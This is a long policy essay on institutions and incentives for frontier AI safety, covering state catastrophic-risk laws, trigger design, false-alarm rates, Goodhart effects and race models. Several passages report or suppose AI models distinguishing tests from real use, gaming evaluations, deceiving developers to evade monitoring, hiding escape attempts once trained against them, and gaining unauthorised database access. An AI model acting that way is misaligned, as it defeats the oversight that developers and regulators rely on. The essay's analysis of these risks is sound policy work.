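# Institutions for AI safety and the incentives that keep AI development from going far wrong

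## What can an institution do to keep AI progress from going far wrong?

Institutions for AI safety are the existing or proposed regulators, auditors, liability rules, company charters and international agreements meant to keep AI development within limits. Their main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or very large damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, covers AI systems that help attackers write malicious code or give expert-level laboratory instructions to people trying to make biological weapons. It also covers "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

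A wrong direction is AI development that violates a stated standard, such as releasing a model whose assessed risk exceeds a set limit. People disagree about what the standard should be. The institutional problem begins once someone has set a standard and a developer has reasons to ignore it.

### How frontier AI advances

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then do many kinds of task, from summarising a document to writing software. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts connect. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can do it. The frontier developers, the companies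 that train the most capable models, include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Google (Gemini) and Meta. China has around ten major developers of its own.

All four of those American companies released new or upgraded models between Tuesday and Thursday of the first week of September 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), citing CNBC. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagships within hours of each other, and Nolan (2026) wondered in *What AI slowdown?* about a race to the bottom. In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新智元 counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September, or one every 19 days from the two companies together. Anthropic's average gap between models fell from 46 days in the first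 half of the year to 26 in the second.

In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison writes that new models are usually incremental improvements, but every now and then one crosses "an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". His example is November 2025, when two modest upgrades, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, took coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) from frequent mistakes to everyday usefulness. It took developers weeks of tinkering to work out how much had changed. This makes oversight harder, because an upgrade that looks small can matter a great deal, and the people closest to the technology may not know it on the day of release.

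### What institutions and incentives are

An institution is a lasting set of rules and the body that applies them, such as a food safety code and its inspectors. *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, by Caleb Watney, describes institutions at their best as "durable systems for turning judgment into legitimate action". Watney, who heads public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, includes organisations outside government. One of his favourite examples is METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do.

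An incentive is what a person or company stands to gain or lose by a choice. Frontier developers have strong incentives to keep releasing products. Anthropic and OpenAI are both heading for stock market listings, with private valuations near a trillion dollars each, IT之家 noted, and all the developers are competing for the same customers' budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the pace of competition can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management, and that they have reasons to keep important information to themselves. The extreme case is a race in which the reward for arriving first is so large that each developer gives up some safety for speed.

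The speed of AI progress is distinct from its direction, though the two are easily confused. If a government halved the rate of releases, every developer would continue in the same direction more slowly. Banning a single dangerous practice might change that direction with little effect on speed. Slowing progress can also help change its direction by giving people time to notice where it is heading and argue about it, but the delay does little good if nobody uses that time.

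An institution can do broadly three things about a bad step: make it less attractive beforehand, detect it, or reverse it.

An institution can discourage a risky step through penalties and lost sales, or by making the alternative more profitable. Watney wants governments to use prizes, procurement and commitments to buy products before they exist, because market incentives alone will not produce many of the most useful applications of AI. Outside auditors and accident investigators can detect problems. Watney proposes an AI counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new agency would study near misses as well as accidents.

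The ability to reverse a model's release deserves more attention than it gets. A company can switch off or retrain a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall them, and other people can remove the safeguards. An institution that wants to keep reversal possible therefore has to act before the weights are public.

Institutions also need to be able to reverse their rules. Watney recalls that two or three years ago the consensus among safety researchers was to include alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in training data, so that models would learn what people wanted. The emerging view is that it should be left out, because models can learn from the same papers how to evade the safeguards they describe. A regulator that had made the earlier practice compulsory would now be enforcing a mistake. This danger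 is called lock-in, and it is the main drawback of making institutions durable.

### An illustration of drift

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much detection is worth. Suppose each release moves a developer's practice one unit in the wrong direction. A checker examines every release and has an independent probability q of catching the drift each time. The drift stops once the checker catches it. How far does the developer's practice drift before then?

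Let D be the expected distance. The developer always takes one step. The checker then stops the drift with probability q. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and the expected remaining distance is again D. So D = 1 + (1 − q)D, which gives D = 1/q. The expected distance is 2 units at q = 0.5 and 10 units at q = 0.1. The chance of a long drift differs far more than the average distance does. The drift has a 12% chance of surviving 20 releases at q = 0.1, but only about a one-in-a-million chance at q = 0.5.

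Now suppose the developer makes six releases a year and the checker comes once a year, after the sixth. Six is a cautious figure, since OpenAI and Anthropic each made at least that many in under nine months of 2026. If the checker looks only at the newest model, with the same probability q of noticing the drift, the expected distance is 6/q. If the checker reviews all six releases, with an independent chance q of catching the drift in each, the expected distance is 6/(1 − (1 − q)⁶).

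| Chance of catching the drift (q) | Check at every release | Yearly check, newest model only | Yearly check, all six releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 6 units | 6 units |
| 0.5 | 2 units | 12 units | 6.1 units |
| 0.1 | 10 units | 60 units | 12.8 units |

Even a perfect yearly check allows six units of drift, the same as a per-release check that catches only one fault in six. Rechecking old releases helps a lot when q is low, but by then most of those models have left service. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Vercel, which hosts web applications, found a half-life of about six weeks for the models its customers use. If that rate held for a year, well under 1% of a model's original traffic would remain at a check a year later. Vercel's customers may switch faster than others, but a half-life three times as long would still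 leave only about an eighth.

By the same arithmetic, cutting the rate to three releases a year halves the drift that a yearly check of the newest model allows. If every release is checked, slowing down changes when somebody catches the drift but not how far it has gone.

OpenAI has had a real, if comic, case of drift across releases. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models used goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives", and that one of them came from training an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the uses of "goblin",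 and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other settings. Investigators found the first link to the cause only after GPT-5.4, as Engadget reported in *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, about four months after GPT-5.1 came out, and removed the faulty reward, but GPT-5.5 still showed the same tendency in early testing.

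The goblin case is more encouraging than the arithmetic in one respect. The habit got easier to see as it grew, so q rose with distance, and a fault like that limits itself. But goblins are plainly visible in the text, whereas a fault that shows only under rare conditions, or that a model does not display during testing, may stay just as hard to see however far it goes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

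This matters more than a low average q would suggest, because the misses then share a cause and are no longer independent. Suppose half of all faults are fairly easy to catch (q = 0.19) and half are nearly invisible (q = 0.01). The average chance is still 0.1, but the expected drift rises from 10 units to about 53, nearly all of it from the nearly invisible half. An institution could therefore report a good average detection rate while missing the faults that cause most of the drift.

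### Is safety mainly an institutional matter?

Researchers disagree about whether institutions are central to AI safety or play a supporting role. In a March 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that they are central. He says too much of his field treats safety as a technical problem with a deadline, assuming that the future is secure if researchers solve alignment before transformative AI arrives. He expects a never-ending struggle to keep AI safe.

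Casper thinks advanced AI will spread, as transformative technologies have before, rather than be monopolised by one coalition. The United States, for example, did not use nuclear weapons to take over the world in the 1940s. Once AI spreads, some developers will almost inevitably be reckless or malicious, and an aligned system will do what they want. Alignment is therefore enough for safety only if the people in control are reliably responsible and interactions among many systems do not cause a disaster. He compares aligned AI to nuclear technology, which reliably produces power or destroys cities as its users intend, but still leaves everyone in danger of war. If a catastrophe comes, he doubts it will be caused by people who were following the best safety practice of their day. He prioritises government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

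Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, objected in the comments that hardly anyone in the field thinks alignment is sufficient. More importantly, he argued that it is necessary because without it, people will keep building ever more powerful systems that do not care whether humans live or die, since doing so is profitable. In his view, humanity can avoid extinction only if it never builds superintelligence, or if it both develops adequate practices and gets the relevant people to follow them. He compared this to research on dangerous viruses, where some laboratories take inadequate precautions but nobody concludes that inventing the strictest containment was a waste of effort.

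Casper replied that he was not against having alignment solutions. He thought the leading companies focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified, and that alignment methods were probably already good enough.

The argument relies heavily on that last claim, which has become less plausible. If models increasingly recognise tests, developers cannot be confident that their methods work, and regulators who enforce those methods cannot know how much they help. Byrnes is right that technical and institutional work each make the other more effective. In the illustration, technical research largely determines how high q can go, and institutions determine whether anyone runs the check and what happens afterwards. None of this undermines Casper's observation about who causes disasters or his doubt about leaving safety to the companies that profit from AI.

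Watney ends up in a similar place by way of an analogy he takes from the writer Michael Nielsen. Societies got safer from fire mostly through building codes, detection systems, insurance and professional fire brigades, and only in small part by improving matches. (They did also invent the safety match, he concedes in a footnote.)

Another commenter objected to the word "never-ending", arguing that the challenge will last a few decades at most. In this commenter's view, powerful AI will either escape human control, in which case institutions won't matter, or make people so much more capable that they can solve today's coordination problems. Casper replied that this kind of view assumes that institutions will inevitably give way to some small regime, or that they should, which he thinks unlikely. The commenter denied assuming this and said only that being smarter solves most coordination problems.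 That may be true, but the objection is a much stronger argument against Casper's time horizon than against his priorities, because if a few decades will settle everything afterwards, that is a reason to want good checks during them.

More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have rejected the idea that superintelligence would sweep institutions aside, and they are nearly as critical of people who want to leave institutions unchanged. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research non-profit, sorts opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI company chiefs take the transformative power seriously but neglect the bottlenecks. Surprisingly, so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology itself. Defenders of the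 status quo do the reverse, treating existing professions and rules as fixed and demanding that the technology fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of the effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see institutions as a source of stability in the meantime, but think they need serious reform to remain one. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery and leave clinical trials as the slow part, so they would start by asking how to make trials faster and more efficient. They grant that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape it, but object when preserving existing arrangements becomes the goal. They also want AI safety to centre on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, with alignment as one defence among several.

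This argument is weaker inside frontier developers, because most of the bottlenecks Kapoor and colleagues describe lie downstream, in the hospitals, courts and offices that adopt AI. 新智元 relays Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research and development that Claude could lead rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If that continues, the steps an overseer most needs to catch will come fastest inside developers, where organisational slowness gives the least protection. But when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. The team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

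## How is a wrong direction turned into a rule that can be enforced?

A rule against releasing models likely to help someone kill large numbers of people is too vague to enforce. Someone has to decide what to measure, what level is too high, at what stage of a model's development or use to measure it, who judges the result, and what happens to a developer whose model fails. People who agree completely about the danger can still disagree about all five.

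### What counts as a catastrophe

American lawmakers have mostly settled on the same thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 people and $1 billion. California's law of September 2025, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

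Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to those of California and New York. But the casualty figure changed during drafting. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set it at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's figure was initially at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. New York's amended law uses California's numbers, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes.

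The same figures later appeared in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). A draft that Anthropic has been showing to members of Congress also uses them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, set different figures in a model bill that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault.

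| Text | People | Damage | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A foreseeable and material risk, from a single incident |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A foreseeable and material risk, from a single incident |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A foreseeable and imminent risk |
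| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 or more dead, or 500 or more seriously injured | $1 billion or more in property, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Actual harm, in one event or over 12 months |

The laws and bills about risk set a numerical threshold for how severe an outcome must be, but not for how likely it must be. Two honest evaluators could agree that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and still disagree about whether that risk is "material" and therefore covered by the law. This gap probably matters more than whether the severity threshold is 50 or 100 people, which makes no difference for an engineered epidemic.

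"Imminent" is a much harder standard to meet than "material". Someone who gets weapons advice from a model may need months to act on it, so an attack may be foreseeable when the model is released without being imminent. By the time it is imminent, withdrawing the model may achieve little. California's definition determines which risks a developer must assess and disclose, whereas the one in Anthropic's draft determines when the government may block a model. It is reasonable to set a stricter test for the stronger power, but this one looks too strict for slow-moving threats.

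### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the capabilities a model shows in tests, its estimated risk, and harm that has already happened.

Computing power is the easiest thing to check. The three state laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure the developer can know before training starts. Officials who review SB 53's definitions must consider whether developers can know this in advance, how simple a definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

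But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as training gets more efficient. Anthropic (2026) sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in its *Advanced AI Framework*, but concedes that dangerous models may come to need less computing and that a capability threshold may then make sense. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year (an assumed rate), an ability that first appeared at 10²⁶ operations would be within reach at 10²⁵ about three years and four months later. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover models that gained the ability with less computing.

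Developers can also keep their training compute just below the threshold. Splitting the training into stages won't help them in California, because the law counts later modifications too. Distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger one's outputs, seems more likely to work, since the law's definition does not mention the computing used to train the stronger model. Tests of company size leave another gap. To reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a developer needs revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in qualifying spending, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, so a small company with a dangerous model would fall outside it. The European Union can designate smaller models directly, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. This closes the gap but leaves developers less certain about whether the rules will apply to them.

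Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they need a model to test, so most of the training money has been spent by the time anyone sees the result. They also miss whatever the testers did not think to look for. SB 53 lets large developers define their own capability thresholds, so a developer can set a high one, pick a convenient test or make little effort to draw out the model's best performance. Test results may also be unreliable because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A legislature can also require a test that nobody yet knows how to run. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a broader complaint about OpenAI's policy blueprint, whose requirements include severe-risk evaluations, saying that it reads as a list of obligations but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

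A risk estimate combines what a model can do with who can use it and how well the safeguards work. A powerful model behind strong safeguards may be less risky than a weaker one whose weights are public, and neither computing power nor a capability test would show that. Estimated risk is therefore the right thing to regulate in principle, but catastrophes are too rare to check the estimates against, and the developer holds most of the information. The developer can also tilt an estimate without lying, by choosing assumptions that each look reasonable. If an attack needs five steps to succeed, a developer who gives each step a 50% chance gets an overall risk of 3%, while a sceptic who gives each step an 80% chance gets 33%.

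A rule triggered by harm that has already happened requires no forecast, although lawyers can dispute what caused the harm. A rule triggered only by a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it, so a harm trigger helps with prevention only if lawmakers set it far lower. California partly does this by requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include a single injury, if it results from stolen weights or loss of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

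SB 53 still leaves a large gap in what developers must report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. If such a model hurt nobody, did no catastrophic damage and did not deceive its developer, the break-in would not count as a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights does not count either until someone is injured. Anthropic's framework would count the theft itself, which is clearly better because nobody can recall stolen weights. Any reporting rule also gives developers a reason not to look too hard for incidents, because they cannot report those they have not discovered.

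California uses all four triggers, each for a different purpose. Computing power determines which developers the law covers, and capability thresholds identify the models that need attention. Risk assessments inform the decision to release, and harm triggers a report. This division is sensible because a crude measure does less damage when it only decides who gets a closer look. The weakness is that a model below the computing threshold never reaches the later checks.

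### When the rule applies and who decides

A rule can apply before training, after training, at release or during use. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model by the time it makes the model available for outsiders to use. A model used only by the developer's own staff would not need a report, although large developers must also assess the risks of internal use. Internal use matters more as AI does more of the research inside these companies, because a dangerous model could be in use for months before any release.

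Letting developers set the thresholds works as a first stage, as long as someone writes further rules later. The Carnegie report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that later rules can use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

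Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge decides whether to suspend a model. As Reuters describes it, independent evaluators who find an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department can then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, and the draft bars every other federal agency from suspending one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that nothing in the draft tells the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The department also could never set a standard for what counts as safe. After the criticism, Anthropic's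 head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the problems.

Anthropic has reason to fear official discretion. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to LawAI, this amounted to an order to withdraw Fable from the public altogether. LawAI calls the episode a "de facto licensing regime" and leaves open whether the decision was wise. A published trigger would have given outsiders a standard for judging the decision.

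A better answer to that fear is to limit what officials may act on, without making them start again in court. Under a version of this in Anthropic's own June framework, an agency could act only on listed violations, one of which is an assessment that finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Consequences could range from fines to restrictions on models already in use. The evaluators' findings would then carry weight, but an agency could not act on a hunch.

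### When the measure becomes the target

Whichever trigger lawmakers choose, developers will have a reason to avoid setting it off. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. The reward encourages them to find ways to improve the measure without improving the thing it stands for.

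This happened at OpenAI in 2025 and 2026. The reward score was meant to measure how well a reply suited the "Nerdy" personality, but high scores came to reflect mentions of goblins as much as nerdiness. Training had reinforced an easier way to score well, without anyone at OpenAI cheating.

A safety measure could fail in the same way. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of rules that require developers to report models' escape attempts. Reports might fall because developers have trained models to stop trying, or because models have learned to try only when nobody is watching. Suppose a developer sees 20 attempts in a year and trains against them. The training prevents 10, teaches the model to hide 8 and leaves 2 visible. Reports fall by 90%, but attempts fall by only 50%, and most of the remaining attempts are hidden.

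Regulators can slow the decay by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often. But results from different years then become harder to compare, and developers will complain, with some justification, that they cannot prepare for a standard they are not allowed to see.

### How many flags are false?

Even a test that nobody games makes mistakes. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and 1 model in 50 is dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. So 98 of the 116 flags, or 84%, are false, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

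This would be awkward for a new regulator. With 50 releases a year, it can expect about five false alarms and one correct alarm, so a developer who insists that its flagged model is safe will be right about five times in six. The regulator will struggle to prove that the correct alarm was correct, because a blocked model never causes the harm. The test also misses a dangerous model about once every ten years, and that failure may be very public. Even if the test performs as designed, the regulator's visible record could be many complaints from companies and one disaster.

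The test is still worth having. A flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 15.5%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.2%. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm, and holding a model back for checks that would find the danger costs $50 million. Releasing a flagged model carries an expected loss of about $155 million, so holding it is worthwhile even though the flag is probably false. For an untested model, the expected loss is only $20 million, so a hold would cost more than it saved.

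It is hard to get people to accept a decision that is usually wrong about the individual model. A court that required proof that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would reject any case based on one such flag. A regulator would do better to announce in advance that a flag is grounds for further examination. If it gave the 116 flagged models a second test with the same error rates, about 16 dangerous models and 10 safe ones would fail again, so most of the remaining flags would be right. But about 4 dangerous models would get through instead of 2. These figures hold only if the two tests make independent mistakes, and the second test would add very little if a model could recognise both.

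### Should the rules stop at catastrophe?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines plans for independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated criteria. The paper argues that most of the plans concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risk, which puts an agenda defined by developers ahead of known and more common harms that fall far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. Developers' priorities also shape the questions evaluators ask, the access they get and what counts as good evidence. The result could be a profession that is formally independent but works largely on developers' terms.

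Kalkar and colleagues would start from how people use a system. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening would need an outside check. Lawmakers would set the criteria, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether they can contest a decision. A definition based on a single incident leaves out much of this, and would never cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of people.

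Anthropic argues for a narrow list on the grounds that the risks it chose are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Its framework would override state law only in areas Congress expressly took over, so states could still regulate other harms. In its proposal for a national transparency framework, Anthropic also says it wants to avoid burdening start-ups and smaller developers whose models carry little catastrophic risk. Sparing them suits legislators who want few companies to complain, though Anthropic itself would be covered.

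False alarms are also a reason to keep a rule narrow when the penalty is a ban. A safe model that faces ten independent tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, has a 65% chance of failing at least one. If any failure could block a release, a regulator that tested for a long list of harms would block most safe models. The problem is much smaller if a failure leads only to disclosure or a fix, which is enough for many everyday harms.

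Some evidence supports the charge that developers set the agenda. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. But Kalkar and colleagues' own survey of legislation includes a Connecticut pilot in which IVOs will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state, so the catastrophe-only model is not universal. A broader definition would not by itself take the agenda away from developers, because under a law like SB 53 they would write their own thresholds for a longer list of harms. Having someone else set the thresholds would be a more direct remedy.

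The list may get shorter. Semafor reports that Senator Ted Cruz has said he is working with two colleagues on legislation about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. If the bill covers only those threats, it will leave out cyberattacks and loss of control, even though models have already exploited unknown software flaws and entered databases without permission.

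## Why would developers take a course they call dangerous?

Some of the people building frontier AI now want it to go slower, though developers have kept releasing new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* That summer, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

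Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A leader would obviously benefit from a rule that freezes everyone's position, so some suspicion is reasonable, though there is also an explanation that doesn't require bad faith.

### One prize, shared risk

Suppose three equally placed developers compete for a prize worth $90 billion, and each can go slowly or fast. A fast developer is twice as likely to win as a slow one. Each developer that goes fast also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would leave all three with nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

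If all three developers go slowly, each can expect $30 billion. If one speeds up, its chance of winning rises from a third to a half, and its expected winnings rise to $40.5 billion even after allowing for the new 10% risk of catastrophe. The other two drop to about $20 billion each. Each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rivals do. But if all three speed up, each again has a one-in-three chance of winning, the risk of catastrophe is 30%, and each can expect only $21 billion.

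Everyone in this example knows the risk exactly and would rather all three had gone slowly. But a developer that now slows down alone gives up $6.6 billion and lowers the risk only to 20%. The sums also leave out everyone who is not a developer, though they would suffer nearly all the harm in a real catastrophe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the formal model of this race. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

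Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. With n teams, the cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the expected gain equal to the added risk gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe.

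Developers can feel enmity without hating each other. Amodei argues that if careful companies did not build AI, they might be leaving it to authoritarian powers. A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Someone who believes both things, and believes that their own company is the careful one, has good reason to mind losing. But if every team feels that way, enmity (e) is high for all of them, and they all cut safety further.

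Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information increases the risk. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or all capabilities are public. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is awkward for transparency laws, because the public can use a published capability test to see how dangerous a model is, and competitors can use it to see how close they are.

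### Gan's model of speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how three labs choose their speed of development during a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research to make models more capable. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, and each lab chooses the share for capability research, called its research share.

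The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. At any moment it equals

(danger of having a model this capable + danger of the step to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. A slower lab therefore knows more by the time its models are powerful, but it also spends longer exposed to the models it already has. Delay is worthwhile only if the first effect is larger.

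A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business of some value, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

How much safety must a month's delay buy before a lab will accept it? Under a common rule that binds all three labs, the month costs them only the delay in getting their money, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. The prize goes to one of them in any case. So the labs as a group gain from any delay that cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025 per month. For a racing lab the hurdle is

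Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to a month's lead, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is tripled because a lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The rest is the fear of losing the prize. Altogether, a racing lab wants 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the labs would want if they moved together.

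| Three labs | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is nearly a ban at first. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end of the 69 months, 0.06% of the lab's computing power is more than all it had at the start. It is hard to imagine governments enforcing such a limit for almost six years. The last row is probably a better guide to what a common rule could achieve, and there the chance of catastrophe is still near one in two.

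The shared hazard and the contest for the prize make each other worse. Each lab counts only a third of the harm, which triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. If speed did not affect the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33%. Gan attributes 91% of the gap between racing and coordination to the contest if he removes the contest first, but 39% if he removes the shared hazard first. The average is 65%.

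In the model, a worried developer also gains little by stopping alone. If one lab drops to the 0.06% share, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the same restriction binds all three labs.

### Why more safety research is not enough

In Gan's model, making every lab do more safety work without limiting its speed reduces the risk but leaves it high. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. With coordination and the same safety share, the chance is 4.1%.

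One reason is that safety effort has diminishing returns. Half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times the effort produces only about 1.6 times the knowledge per month. Another reason is that safety work reduces the hazard that another month of delay would remove, while the prize stays as attractive as before, so racing labs speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 75%.

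The faster race adds only about 8 percentage points of risk, since Gan's equations would still give a risk of about 46% if research stayed at 50%. Most of the remaining danger comes from the pace the labs were already keeping. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes about three months at full speed, too little time for extra researchers to learn much. Coordination lowers the risk to 5.8% even at the original 5% safety share. Once the labs have slowed down, the extra safety spending lowers it by less than 2 more points.

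The 75% figure is odd, though, because together with the 25% for safety it leaves no computing power for customers. This doesn't matter in the model, where revenue from customers does not enter the labs' payoff, but it would matter to a real company preparing to list on the stock market. Such a company would probably keep some computing power for paying users, and so lose less of the safety gain than Gan calculates.

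### Shared findings and the White House accord

In Gan's model, a common rule stops the race, and so does having every lab publish all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward, so a lab that adds to the pace bears the full hazard relative to what it gains. The labs slow to the coordinated pace without anyone ordering them to.

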